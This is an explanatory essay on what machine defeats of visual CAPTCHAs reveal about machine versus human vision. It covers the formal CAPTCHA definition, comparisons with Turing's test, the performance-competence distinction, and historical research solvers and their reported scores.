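# What CAPTCHA defeats show about machine and human vision

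## What a CAPTCHA tests, and four meanings of "as good as a human"

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test that websites use to tell people from programs. Most people see one at the end of a form, where they have to type out a warped word or pick the buses from a grid of photographs before the site will open an email account or sell a concert ticket. Sites use these tests because a program (a "bot") can fill in the same form thousands of times. In an early case from 1997, described in course notes from Rutgers University, Andrei Broder and his team at the search engine AltaVista found spammers submitting web addresses automatically to raise their rankings. The team made submitters read distorted text in an image, which people could do but the character-recognition software of the time could not.

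Machines have since solved almost every kind of visual CAPTCHA. Whether this shows that computers now see as well as people do depends on what the tests measured and on what "as well as" means.

### How the test works

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most humans pass and current programs fail. The program holds the right answers, and no person is involved in generating or grading the tests.

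The program that gives the test never has to read the distorted text, because it starts with the answer. To make a text challenge, it picks a word, draws it, and then bends and smudges the drawing. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that a CAPTCHA needs an automatic way to produce each problem together with its solution, which rules out many otherwise suitable problems.

Photographs are hard to use in a CAPTCHA because they do not come with a list of what is in them. reCAPTCHA, a service that von Ahn's team launched in 2007 and Google bought in 2009, provided one way to use material without an answer to check against. According to the Rutgers notes, it showed each visitor two words, one that the system already knew and one from a scanned book that software had failed to read. Visitors passed if they typed the known word correctly. Once enough people had typed the same thing for the other word,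 their answer was used to digitize the book.

A CAPTCHA's *challenge distribution* is the range of challenges it can produce and how often each one occurs. EZ-Gimpy, an early text CAPTCHA that Yahoo used, had a narrow one. It showed one distorted word from a list of 850 common English words, so a program that could make out three or four letters could often guess the rest. BaffleText, from 2003, looked like much the same test to a person, but it used nonsense strings, so a program could not use a word list to guess the missing letters.

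### The visual kinds

Not every CAPTCHA is visual. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) uses an earlier survey's classification of CAPTCHAs into ten groups, including audio, arithmetic and phone-sensor tests. Visual CAPTCHAs fall roughly into five kinds.

Distorted text is the oldest kind of CAPTCHA. The visitor sees a row of letters, which may be moving or have lines drawn across them, and types them.

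Picture grids came next, and the Rutgers notes describe three forms of them in reCAPTCHA. In the simplest, the visitor sees nine photographs in a 3×3 grid and selects all those with bridges. The second replaces each photograph the visitor clicks, until no bridges are left. The third divides a single photograph into a 4×4 grid and asks for every square that contains part of an object, such as a motorcycle. This is harder because the visitor has to judge where the object's edges are as well as identify it.

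In a rotation puzzle, the visitor turns a picture until it stands upright. *What's Up CAPTCHA?*, by Gossweiler, Kamvar and Baluja, proposed one at Google in 2009, and its method of choosing pictures affects what a later defeat would mean. The designers started with a large pool, such as the results of an image search. Software removed any picture with a face, such as a portrait, or a large block of text, since either reveals which way is up. Then 180 trained classifiers each guessed the upright position of the remaining pictures. If most of them confidently agreed, the designers dropped the picture as too easy for machines. They also dropped it if the guesses scattered widely, because it probably had no clear upright position. Finally, real users tried the remaining pictures, and the designers removed any on which people's answers varied a lot. A photograph of a bird might pass all these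 tests.

This is *item selection*, which means building a test from the items that current programs fail. It makes the test effective at keeping programs out, but it also makes the gap between people and machines wider on the test than on ordinary photographs. Gossweiler and colleagues reported that software could already orient typical holiday snapshots about 90% of the time.

A slider puzzle shows a picture with a piece missing, and the visitor drags the piece into the hole. Geetest, a CAPTCHA company, supplies a common version. Interactive puzzles, the most loosely defined family, are small games that take several actions. In one from Arkose Labs, another supplier, the visitor presses arrows to turn an object to the right position, so this family overlaps with rotation puzzles.

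To see how common each type is, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites by hand for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. They found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them, sliders on 14, distorted text on 14 and game-based puzzles on 9. More unusual types appeared on single sites, including an imitation of a scratch-off lottery ticket. In a much larger commercial dataset that they cite, covering 15.2 million sites with CAPTCHAs, reCAPTCHA accounted for 97.3%. A program that beats reCAPTCHA can therefore be described, with some justification, as beating most of the web's CAPTCHAs, even though it handles only a small part of the variety above.

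### Scores for behaviour

Many checks now in use rely little on a puzzle, and some have none. This change came once software could read distorted text. In *Are you a robot?*, Shet (2014), Google's product manager for reCAPTCHA, announced a version (later known as v2) in which most visitors would only tick a box marked "I'm not a robot". The software, which Google called a risk analysis engine, scored the visitor's whole engagement with the page before, during and after the click. A picture challenge appeared only when the score was inconclusive.

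The signals have little to do with eyesight. In their reCAPTCHA study, Searles and colleagues summarize earlier research which found that the signals include Google tracking cookies, browsing history and browser features such as screen resolution. Sophos' *Invisible reCAPTCHA means no more clicking on kitten pictures* (2017) reports Shet's remark that how a mouse moves just before the click can separate a person from a bot.

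Many reCAPTCHA v2 users never saw a picture challenge. Liu (2018) reported in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* that about half passed with a single click. In the user study that Searles and Nakatsuka's team ran alongside their website inspection, 85% of participants did so on the easiest setting and 71% on the strictest, though Google did not reveal which participants had seen which task. Version 3 dropped the challenge. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for each request, and the site decides how to use it. In its *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation, Google suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5.

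The newest step relies even less on vision. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, April 2026) describes a system that verifies most visitors in the background. When it detects possible fraud by an automated agent, it can ask the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone to show that a human is present. Zhen calls this challenge "AI-resistant". It does not depend on people being better than machines at recognizing anything.

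A program can pass a live check without looking at a picture if its browser and cursor seem ordinary, or label every photograph correctly and still fail because its browsing history is empty. Sliders can test both behavior and vision, since the supplier may check the timing of the drag as well as where the piece ends up. A report that a program "got past a CAPTCHA" is therefore evidence about vision only if there was a visual challenge and the program's answer decided the outcome. Researchers get clearer evidence by collecting challenges, presenting them away from any live site, and grading only the answers.

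### Who takes the test, and how to count a pass

The evidence covers three kinds of machine. A *specialised solver* is a program built or trained for one family of CAPTCHA, and it can do nothing else. For example, given a grid and the word "bridge", it returns the matching squares. A *vision-language model* is a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. It can take the same grid with an instruction in plain English and reply "squares two, five and six", although it wasn't built for grids. An *agent* is a model that operates software by looking at the screen, clicking, dragging and typing.

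An agent has to act on what it sees. It may identify the right squares but click slightly to one side of them, or release the slider too early. Its score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model the task and carries out its actions. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor vision for an agent than for a model that only had to name the squares.

Results usually come as a *pass rate*, the share of challenges solved. *Pass@1* counts only the first try. *Pass@3* counts a challenge as solved if at least one of three tries succeeded, so it can overstate how well a model does on a single try. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any challenge on each try, and its tries are independent. It fails all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so its pass@3 is 87.5% while its pass@1 is 50%. If instead it always solves half the challenges and never solves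 the other half, both figures are 50%. In either case, it is a mistake to compare a machine's pass@3 with people's pass rate on one try.

The *human baseline* is the score of actual people on the same items under stated conditions. It is lower than most readers would guess. In their main study, Searles and Nakatsuka's team had 1,000 online workers solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Accuracy on reCAPTCHA's picture challenges was about 81% on both the easy and the strict setting. On hCaptcha, a rival picture-based service, it was 81.4% on the easy setting and 70.6% on the difficult one. Some of those failures were probably disagreements with the answer key, such as whether the pole counts as part of the traffic light, and not failures to see. Still, a machine that gets four in five picture challenges right has reached the human score.

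The test conditions matter as much as the number. For distorted text, the researchers had no access to grades, so they showed each image to three people and measured how often at least two gave the same reply. This happened for 65% of the text images, or 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization in the same replies. They could obtain no accuracy figures for the Geetest and Arkose puzzles. The participants were also people willing to solve CAPTCHAs for money, and in a follow-up study, 30% of those who started gave up before the end.

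### Four claims

"Machines now match human vision" can mean at least four things, and a hypothetical solver for picture grids can show the differences. Suppose its builders train it on a great many squares from one service, all daytime street photographs, with a dozen possible prompts such as "bridges" or "buses". They then test it on new grids from the same service, and it solves 81 in 100. A panel of people, given the same grids, also solves 81 in 100.

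A solver has *score parity* when it is right as often as people on one set of challenges. The test then no longer keeps the program out, which is all that matters to the website. Score parity is the weakest of the four claims about vision.

*Transfer* is the ability to keep that accuracy when the challenges change in ways that do not trouble people. If the service switched to photographs taken at night, or to pencil drawings, people would hardly notice, but the accuracy of a solver that had learned what bridges look like from one company's daytime pictures might fall to 30 in 100. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the original score, because the fresh grids came from the same challenge distribution as the training set.

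*Breadth* means that a single system matches people across the range of visual tasks they find easy. The panel could turn a photograph upright or count the people in it without preparation, but the solver cannot attempt either task because it can only choose squares. A long list of defeated CAPTCHAs does not establish breadth if a different program beat each one.

The last claim is *likeness of errors and process*, that the machine fails where people fail and reaches its answers in a similar way. Equal scores don't establish this. People might fail mostly on grids where the bridge is a thin line on the horizon, while the solver fails on bridges over roads because it was relying on water to identify bridges. Such a solver would differ from people in both errors and process. Researchers measure the similarity of errors as *error consistency*, how much more often two observers fail on the same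 items than their accuracies alone would produce. Here people and the solver each fail 19% of the grids, so if their failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same grid about 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). An overlap well above that would suggest that the same things are hard for both. It would not show that they use a similar process, since two different systems can fail on the same blurred photograph because the information is missing.

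The defeats of CAPTCHAs may show that machines see as people do, or that they have mastered one fixed set of challenges after another. To decide, we have to check which of these four claims each kind of evidence can support.

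## The formal argument, and the comparison with the Turing test

In the paper that defined the CAPTCHA, von Ahn and colleagues also argued that a broken CAPTCHA is good news, because anyone who writes a program that passes one has solved an open problem in artificial intelligence (AI). If they are right, each of the many defeated CAPTCHAs marks a scientific advance, and the only remaining question is how large each advance was.

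### The definitions of 2003

The argument takes its form from cryptography. Nobody can prove that a test people pass is impossible for every program, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is already a program that passes it. Cryptographers similarly can't prove that splitting a very large number into its prime factors takes impossibly long, so they assume it, and then prove that anyone who broke their cipher could also factor large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues used the same kind of proof, with an unsolved AI problem in place of factoring.

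In the formal argument, an AI problem is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f gives each instance its correct answer. For a text CAPTCHA, S contains every distorted image the program could draw, D makes some words or distortions more frequent than others, and f returns the word in the image. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly more often than a chosen rate δ, however long they take.

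A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it correctly answers at least a share δ of the instances drawn from D and never takes longer than τ. The share δ is lower than what some people achieve, and it can be much lower. A problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions. At least a share α of people must pass it with a probability above β. And it must be possible to turn any program that passes with a probability above η into a (δ, τ) solution to some hard AI problem, by writing a second program that calls the first. With α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.1, at least nine people in ten must pass more than 80% of the time, and any program that passes more than 10% of the time must yield a solution to the hard problem. Only measurement can establish the condition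 about people, and the result may differ between groups. Color-blind people, for instance, might do badly on a test that depends on color.

The definition also assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices it makes each time. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a test in which the visitor sees a paragraph, either taken from a large secret book or generated by a computer, and must say whether it makes sense. This test might keep programs out for years, but an attacker who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI, so the definition excludes it. By the same rule, a picture grid whose protection depends on a private collection of labeled photographs is not a CAPTCHA in the 2003 sense, and neither is a behavior score that the supplier calculates by secret rules. Much of what websites now use is therefore not covered by the theorem.

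### From a broken test to a solved problem

Von Ahn and colleagues called the result a win-win situation because either the CAPTCHA holds and websites can tell people from programs, or it breaks and someone has solved a useful AI problem. They required the underlying problem to be useful, and gave an example. A program that can undo image distortions would let two people send each other messages hidden in ordinary pictures, even if a censor altered every picture on the way.

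They proved, for two families of tests, that a program that passes the test has solved the underlying AI problem. In the first family, PIX, the testing program picks an image, distorts it and asks for its label. One version shows a distorted picture of an animal and offers twenty names to choose from, and Yahoo's distorted words follow the same pattern. The proof for PIX is very short because the test is itself the AI problem, so the theorem can't show that a program that passes has solved anything wider than the test.

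The second family, MATCHA, needs a real conversion. The program shows two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose someone has written a solver for this and wants to use it on a harder problem, recovering the original of a distorted picture. They can compare the distorted picture with every original in the collection, keep those that the solver accepts as matches, and pick one of them at random. The solver's occasional false matches add up as the collection grows. If it passes the test with probability η and the collection has N pictures, the proof guarantees a success rate on the harder problem of at least

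η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pictures and a solver that passes 99% of the time, this comes to 0.99/21, or about 4.7%. That is far better than guessing, but it means a near-perfect score on the test guarantees only a low success rate on the underlying problem.

In both families, the distribution D is part of the problem. A solution for one distribution may be useless for another, and the theorem doesn't help adapt it. A program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik passed Yahoo's CAPTCHA about 80% of the time, but the paper notes that there was no formal proof that a program able to do this could read text under other distortions. Mori and Malik claimed significant progress in text recognition generally. They may have been right, but the support for that has to come from how their method works or from tests on other text. Among the four claims, the pass rate is evidence about score parity, while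 the claim of general progress is about transfer.

Commercial pressure can narrow the distribution further. According to *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, an article about the early CAPTCHAs, Udi Manber of Yahoo was reluctant to use the full Gimpy test without more user testing because he feared it would put off many human visitors. Yahoo used a simplified version, so a solver only had to beat a test that customers would tolerate.

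The inference fails altogether when a solver exploits a flaw in the generator. Suppose a CAPTCHA asks whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and its designers took all the cat pictures from a website that saves images at lower quality. A program could pass by measuring image quality, without recognizing either animal. The theorem still holds, since the program gives the right answers on D. But the problem on D was never hard, and the researchers who agreed that it was were thinking of telling cats from dogs in general. In *Solving Avatar Captchas Automatically*, Korayem, Mohamed and colleagues matched human scores at separating real faces from computer-generated ones, and suspected that biases in the image sets explained much of their success. If a program can predict the generator's random choices, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that those choices are hidden.

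The clause about the AI community is also weaker than it looks. It makes hardness depend on what researchers believe at a given date, and they may believe a problem is hard because few of them have tried it. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet published their own image problems as challenges, so there was no way to tell how long the problems would last. They also noted that many researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. Under the definition, once a program solves the underlying problem, that problem is no longer hard and a test that relied on it is no longer a CAPTCHA, so machines can never have beaten every CAPTCHA in the formal sense.

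### Broken is far below parity

Websites call a test broken at a much lower success rate than most readers would expect, because a bot can try again. If a program solves a share p of challenges and the site allows k independent tries, its chance of getting in at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A program that solves 30% of challenges has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.7³), and one that solves 1% has about a 63% chance in a hundred tries. Both solve rates are far below the 81% that Searles and Nakatsuka's participants scored on reCAPTCHA's pictures, but either could be enough to make the test useless against someone opening thousands of accounts.

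The site can respond by requiring more than one pass. Von Ahn and colleagues showed that repeating a test in series can widen any gap between people and programs as far as the designer likes. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts this to 1%, but it would also cut an 81% human pass rate to about 66%. A more forgiving rule is to give five challenges and require at least three passes. If every round is independent, people who pass 81% of single challenges then get through about 95% of the time, and a program that passes 30% gets through about 16% of the time. But few visitors would put up with five challenges to buy a ticket.

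Repeating the test can separate people from programs only while their scores differ. When the scores are equal, any rule that keeps out more programs also keeps out more people. Parity therefore has a definite meaning in the theory of CAPTCHAs, but it is a much stronger condition than "broken". A program reported to have broken a CAPTCHA could have a success rate anywhere from a few percent to the human score.

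### Turing's test and its reversals

The T in CAPTCHA stands for Turing, which encourages people to read a CAPTCHA's defeat as a machine passing Turing's test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and must work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

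The judge in Turing's test is a person, who can weigh an odd or evasive reply, while a CAPTCHA is judged by a program that compares the reply with a stored answer. Turing's interrogator can also follow up by asking what an answer meant, which a machine that has memorized good answers to common questions would struggle to explain. A typical CAPTCHA selects its challenge before the visitor has done anything and doesn't adapt it to the reply. Turing's five minutes of questioning can also cover many subjects, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem. A CAPTCHA takes a few seconds and usually tests one ability.

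The two tests also have different criteria for passing. Turing's machine has to be indistinguishable from a person, and he expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because quick and perfect sums would reveal it as a machine. A visual CAPTCHA requires the correct answer, so a program that reads distorted text far better than any person still passes. In this respect, the behavior scores that have replaced many puzzles are closer to Turing's idea, since they depend on whether the visitor moves and browses like a person.

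Failing either test shows little. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose his game, so he took success as good evidence of thinking but did not take failure as evidence against it. Similarly, a visitor who fails a CAPTCHA may be a bot or a person whose judgment differs from the answer key.

Moni Naor, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, first proposed using such a test to guard websites. He did so in *Verification of a human in the loop*, a manuscript that some writers date to 1996 and von Ahn and colleagues date to 1997. Naor suggested that a web service should give each visitor a problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs fail on "a non-negligible fraction of the instances". This is a very weak requirement, since a problem would still qualify if a program got most instances right. Naor put "Turing Test" in quotation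 marks, and von Ahn and colleagues later called such systems "Automated Turing Tests".

Others called CAPTCHAs reverse Turing tests. *Artifacial* (Rui and Liu, 2003) used the phrase in its subtitle for a CAPTCHA based on facial features. The test is reversed in that a machine is the judge and people have to convince it that they are human, although the bot is still trying to pass as human, as in Turing's game. The phrase can also mean something unrelated to CAPTCHAs, a game in which a person tries to pass as a machine. Turing mentioned that possibility and thought the person would do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away.

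### A test with unpredictable questions

Some researchers have tried to build a visual test that is closer to Turing's. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) starts from the complaint that researchers graded vision systems on finding and labeling objects, while people can tell a story about a picture. In a press release reprinted by Neuroscience News as *Researchers Develop 'Visual Turing Test'*, Stuart Geman said that researchers tend to "teach to the test", and that it might be wise to set a new one just out of reach of current systems.

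The test is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about one photograph. A program called the query engine proposes a question, and a human operator either supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The vision system then answers, receives the correct answer, and gets the next question. For a street scene, the first question might be whether there is a person in the left half of the picture. The next might be whether there is exactly one, then whether that person is carrying something, and then whether they are closer to the camera than the parked car. The questions have a fixed form, so the system doesn't need language skills.

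The engine chooses each question so that, given all the correct answers so far, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. It estimates these likelihoods from a training set of pictures. A system that knows only what streets usually look like would therefore score about 50%, and would have to look at the picture to do better. EZ-Gimpy's short word list had allowed this kind of guessing from prior knowledge.

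Each unpredictable answer rules out about half of the training pictures that had matched so far, so after ten such answers only about one in a thousand still matches. The engine then has few examples left for judging whether the next answer is predictable, unless it ignores earlier answers that are irrelevant to the next question. A system with better statistics about streets than the engine has might also guess some answers without looking at the picture.

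A high score on Geman and colleagues' test would be better evidence of breadth than a defeated CAPTCHA, because the questions cover objects, their properties and their relations, and the system can't predict which question will come next. That breadth would still be limited to a fixed vocabulary. The test could never be a CAPTCHA, because a person has to supply the correct answers. Geman and colleagues could use ordinary photographs because they gave up automatic grading.

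Despite its name, the test doesn't measure whether a system sees the way people do. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026) proposes a test that does, based on ten known properties of early human vision, such as the way the response to contrast levels off as contrast rises. A network could label every photograph correctly and still fail it. Medical researchers use "visual Turing test" differently, for a test of images. In *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, eight gastroenterology experts judged whether pictures of the gut were real or computer-generated.

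### Performance and competence

All these tests record what a system does, but we also want to know what it can do. Cognitive scientists call the first *performance* and the second *competence*, a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error but still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that anyone comparing people with machines needs this distinction in both directions.

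A solver can pass a CAPTCHA without competence by relying on some regularity in its pictures, just as a student can pass an exam by cheating. Failure despite competence gets less attention. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge, but poor control of their hands hides it. Similarly, an agent can find the right squares in a CAPTCHA and still fail because it misclicks.

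People already get the benefit of this distinction. They fail about one reCAPTCHA picture challenge in five, but nobody concludes that they can't recognize a bus. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the opposite treatment of machines "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For example, a solver that gets 81% of grids right looks poor if we assume that people get them all right.

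Firestone gives three ways to make a comparison fairer, each supported by an experiment. One is to give machines human limits. Researchers had long known that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a network mislabel it. Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to work on networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. The altered pictures then fooled people too, at least at a brief glance, so that a cat looked like a dog. Part of the original difference between people and machines had come from the eye and the screen, and had little to do with how either recognizes a cat.

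The opposite approach is to impose machines' limits on people. Networks had labeled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels seemed bizarre, but the networks could only output labels from a fixed list, which didn't include descriptions like "gray bars on a swirly background". Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, and people chose the same labels as the networks more often than chance would predict.

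A fair comparison between humans and networks sometimes requires testing them on different images. Human recognition drops suddenly when a crop of a picture gets slightly too small. Networks seemed to decline gradually when tested on crops chosen using human responses, but when Funke and colleagues chose crops using a network's own responses, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

Fairer conditions don't always remove the difference between people and machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to classify two simple shapes as the same or different, and the networks did little better than chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Neither the display nor the list of answers could explain this, so Firestone took it as a real difference in competence, for networks of that design. Even this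 conclusion needs care, because a network that fails under one training method may succeed under another. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections, although earlier researchers had thought they did.

An obvious reply is that people can measure only performance, not competence, and that anyone attached to a system can blame its failures on the test format. This reply is sufficient for a website's purposes. It also has something in common with the reasoning of Turing, who proposed his game because he thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss.

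The reply is right that a single score doesn't show how a solver reached its answers. But a claim about competence also predicts what will happen when the conditions change, and we can test that. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case from language. People had beaten language models at following sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. We can test an excuse about format the same way, by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the score rises. If an agent's supporters say that it failed only because it had to click, they can let it name the squares instead.

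Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a machine must lack a competence if it works differently from us. A program that has learned a general method can add, even if no person has ever used that method, whereas one that has memorized a table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table. On this view, competence depends more on whether a method works on new cases than on whether it resembles ours, so a solver could recognize bridges well in an unhuman way. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to find out why a system fails is to look inside it. Firestone is more cautious, because differences in input that distort behavior can also distort what researchers find inside, and he would use both behavioral and internal evidence.

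We do need more evidence from a machine than from a person, though. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that when a person does one difficult thing, we can reasonably assume they can do many related things, but that we can't assume this of a machine. Somebody therefore has to test whether a CAPTCHA solver's ability transfers to related tasks.

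## Specialised solvers on fixed sets of challenges

Between 2003 and 2024, several research teams built solvers for text or picture CAPTCHAs and published their methods. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because general models can attempt the same challenges without special training. *Robot Visions* (2026) claims in its subtitle to break reCAPTCHA "at Zero Cost and Zero Shot", where "zero shot" means without examples of the task. But the older solvers' high scores are easier to interpret, because we know what each solver learned from, which is rarely true of a general model.

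### Known words and known positions

The earliest solvers got a lot of help from what their builders knew about the test. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described the solver for Yahoo's CAPTCHA that von Ahn and colleagues had discussed. The program picks points along the edges in an image and records roughly how far away the other edge points are from each one, and in which directions. A point at the top of an A has a similar record in most pictures of an A, even a bent one, so the program can look for matches with a stored set of clean letters.

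Mori and Malik wrote two versions of their solver for EZ-Gimpy, the one-word test that Yahoo used. The first finds possible letters, joins neighbors into strings, and discards any string, such as "ghxr", that isn't in the test's dictionary (561 words in the copy they used). It started from 26 clean pictures of letters and read 158 of 191 new images correctly (83%). The second version compares whole words with the image and read 176 of the 191 correctly (92%).

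The full Gimpy test overlays ten words in pairs and asks for any three of them. Single letters cut out of these images are almost impossible to read, even for a person, but the whole words are clear. The whole-word version used this, and also the small dictionary of 411 words, in which the first or last two letters of a word leave few candidates. It passed on 33% of 24 images, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 53%.

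Mori and Malik pointed out that the words were flat, with no shading or change of viewpoint, so the tests left out much of what makes real objects hard to recognize. They did not measure how well people did on the tests or try the program on any other CAPTCHA. Both versions of the program can only answer with a word from the dictionary, so they would get every nonsense string in BaffleText wrong, though these strings would hardly trouble a person.

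EZ-Gimpy can also be solved without such a general method. Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, read 99% of its images with a correlation algorithm, which measures how closely a stored picture matches the image. A near-perfect score on EZ-Gimpy is therefore weak evidence that a program can recognize objects in clutter.

To solve a text CAPTCHA, a person or program must find where each character is (segmentation) and decide which character it is (recognition). Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, found that most of the text CAPTCHAs they studied tested only recognition, because the characters were easy to separate. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft (2005), in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, then compared people and machines at recognition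 in seven experiments, each with one kind of distortion or clutter that grew from mild to extreme. In each, they trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on 90,000 distorted characters and tested it on 10,000 more. For comparison, 44 employees of a large software company typed characters with the same distortions, shown one to a box and ten to a screen.

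People and the network were both close to perfect at mild settings, and in most of the experiments the network did better than people as the distortion grew. The difference was clearest with "local warp", which ripples the strokes of a letter. People read almost everything up to a setting of 40 but did poorly at 60, while the network still got more than 99.5% right at 60 and over 96% at 80. Both did much worse when thick arcs crossed the letters, because the arcs left so little of each letter to read, but the network still did better than people.

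This is evidence that a machine can outdo people at a visual task. Carelessness can't explain people's lower scores, since the same people read the milder letters almost perfectly under the same conditions. But the network had trained on 90,000 letters with the same kind of distortion, all in 30-point Times New Roman, and the people had no such training. The study doesn't show how well the network would perform on another font. And if the network can read letters that most people can't, it is probably using information in the ripples that people don't use, so its higher score is a reason to doubt that it recognises letters the way people do.

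Each picture also contained only one character, in a roughly known position, which made the task easier for both people and the network than a real CAPTCHA. Chellapilla and colleagues thought that people very likely separate and recognize characters at the same time. If so, the network outperformed people on one part of what they normally do as a single task. The team concluded that CAPTCHAs would have to rely on making characters hard to separate. Their companion paper, *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), warned that the tests were already getting harder for real users while attackers improved.

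### Learning from millions of examples

The next solver had no separate step for finding the characters. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a single network at Google to read house numbers for its maps. It takes in a whole image X, estimates how many characters there are (L), and separately estimates which character is in each place (S₁, S₂ and so on). The probability it gives to a reading s with n characters is

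P(s | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X)

and it answers with the most probable reading. In the paper's worked example, the network gives a 90% chance that a house number has three digits, and 90% to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5, so "175" gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It also gives a 9% chance that there are four digits, because the edge of a door looks a little like a 1. But it gives that 1 only a 20% chance, so "1751" comes to about 1.3%.

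The team then trained a similar network on millions of images of reCAPTCHA's hardest text and tested it on 100,000 images. It read 99.8% of them correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues included the CAPTCHAs to check whether their approach was general. Nearly the same design learned two quite different kinds of text, so in that sense it was. But they trained a new network for the CAPTCHAs, so the experiment doesn't show that either network could read the other's images. They also didn't test people on the CAPTCHAs. The paper's human score of 98% is for transcribing house numbers.

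Google's networks read text distorted to defeat machines more accurately than house numbers in ordinary photographs, where they got 96% right on a public set and 91% on a larger, more varied one. Part of the difference comes from wrong labels in the house-number data. But photographs also vary in ways nobody planned, while a CAPTCHA program draws every image by the same rules. With millions of examples, a network can learn the results of those rules very well.

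Bursztein and colleagues, in *The End is Nigh* (2014), also combined separating the letters with recognising them. They tested their algorithm on eight text CAPTCHAs, a wider variety than in Google's experiment, without writing separation rules for each. But they knew which eight CAPTCHAs they were targeting, so the experiment doesn't show how a solver handles a change that its training didn't cover.

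### The spacing test

Vicarious, a San Francisco company that hoped to build general AI, built a CAPTCHA solver that needed very few examples and compared it with a conventional network on images outside the usual range. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George and colleagues, 2017) reported the work in *Science*. Vicarious called its model a Recursive Cortical Network because it borrowed ideas from the brain's visual cortex. Computer Vision News (2018) noted that the model used no deep learning and that all the methods behind it dated from before 2006.

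The model is generative, meaning it contains a description of how letters produce an image, and it reads an image by searching for the letters that best explain it. In WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017), Dileep George, who led the work, explained that during training the model builds an internal model of each letter, with its contours and interior distinct from the background. A striped A can therefore match the same outline as a black one. Links between neighboring parts of an outline let the outline bend a long way and still count as the same letter.

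The model learns letters individually and can then combine them, so it can interpret a tangle of lines as two letters, one partly hidden behind the other. This also deals with the segmentation problem, because interpreting the image as letters includes locating each one.

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reported that one model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's text challenges, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Humans scored 87.4% on the reCAPTCHA text, according to Inside Science. The model was trained on five examples per character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. For an alphabet of 62 letters and digits, that would be 310 pictures, whereas Google had used millions. ITPro's *Artificial Intelligence outsmarts CAPTCHA security* reported that earlier programs needed 50,000 times more training. The abstract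 of the *Science* paper gives a 300-fold reduction in training, but for a different task, reading text in photographs of scenes.

The score of Vicarious' model isn't impressive by itself. It was about 21 points below the human score, and Axios noted that other deep-learning approaches were more accurate. Four years earlier, Google's conventional network had scored 99.8%, higher than the human score, though on different images.

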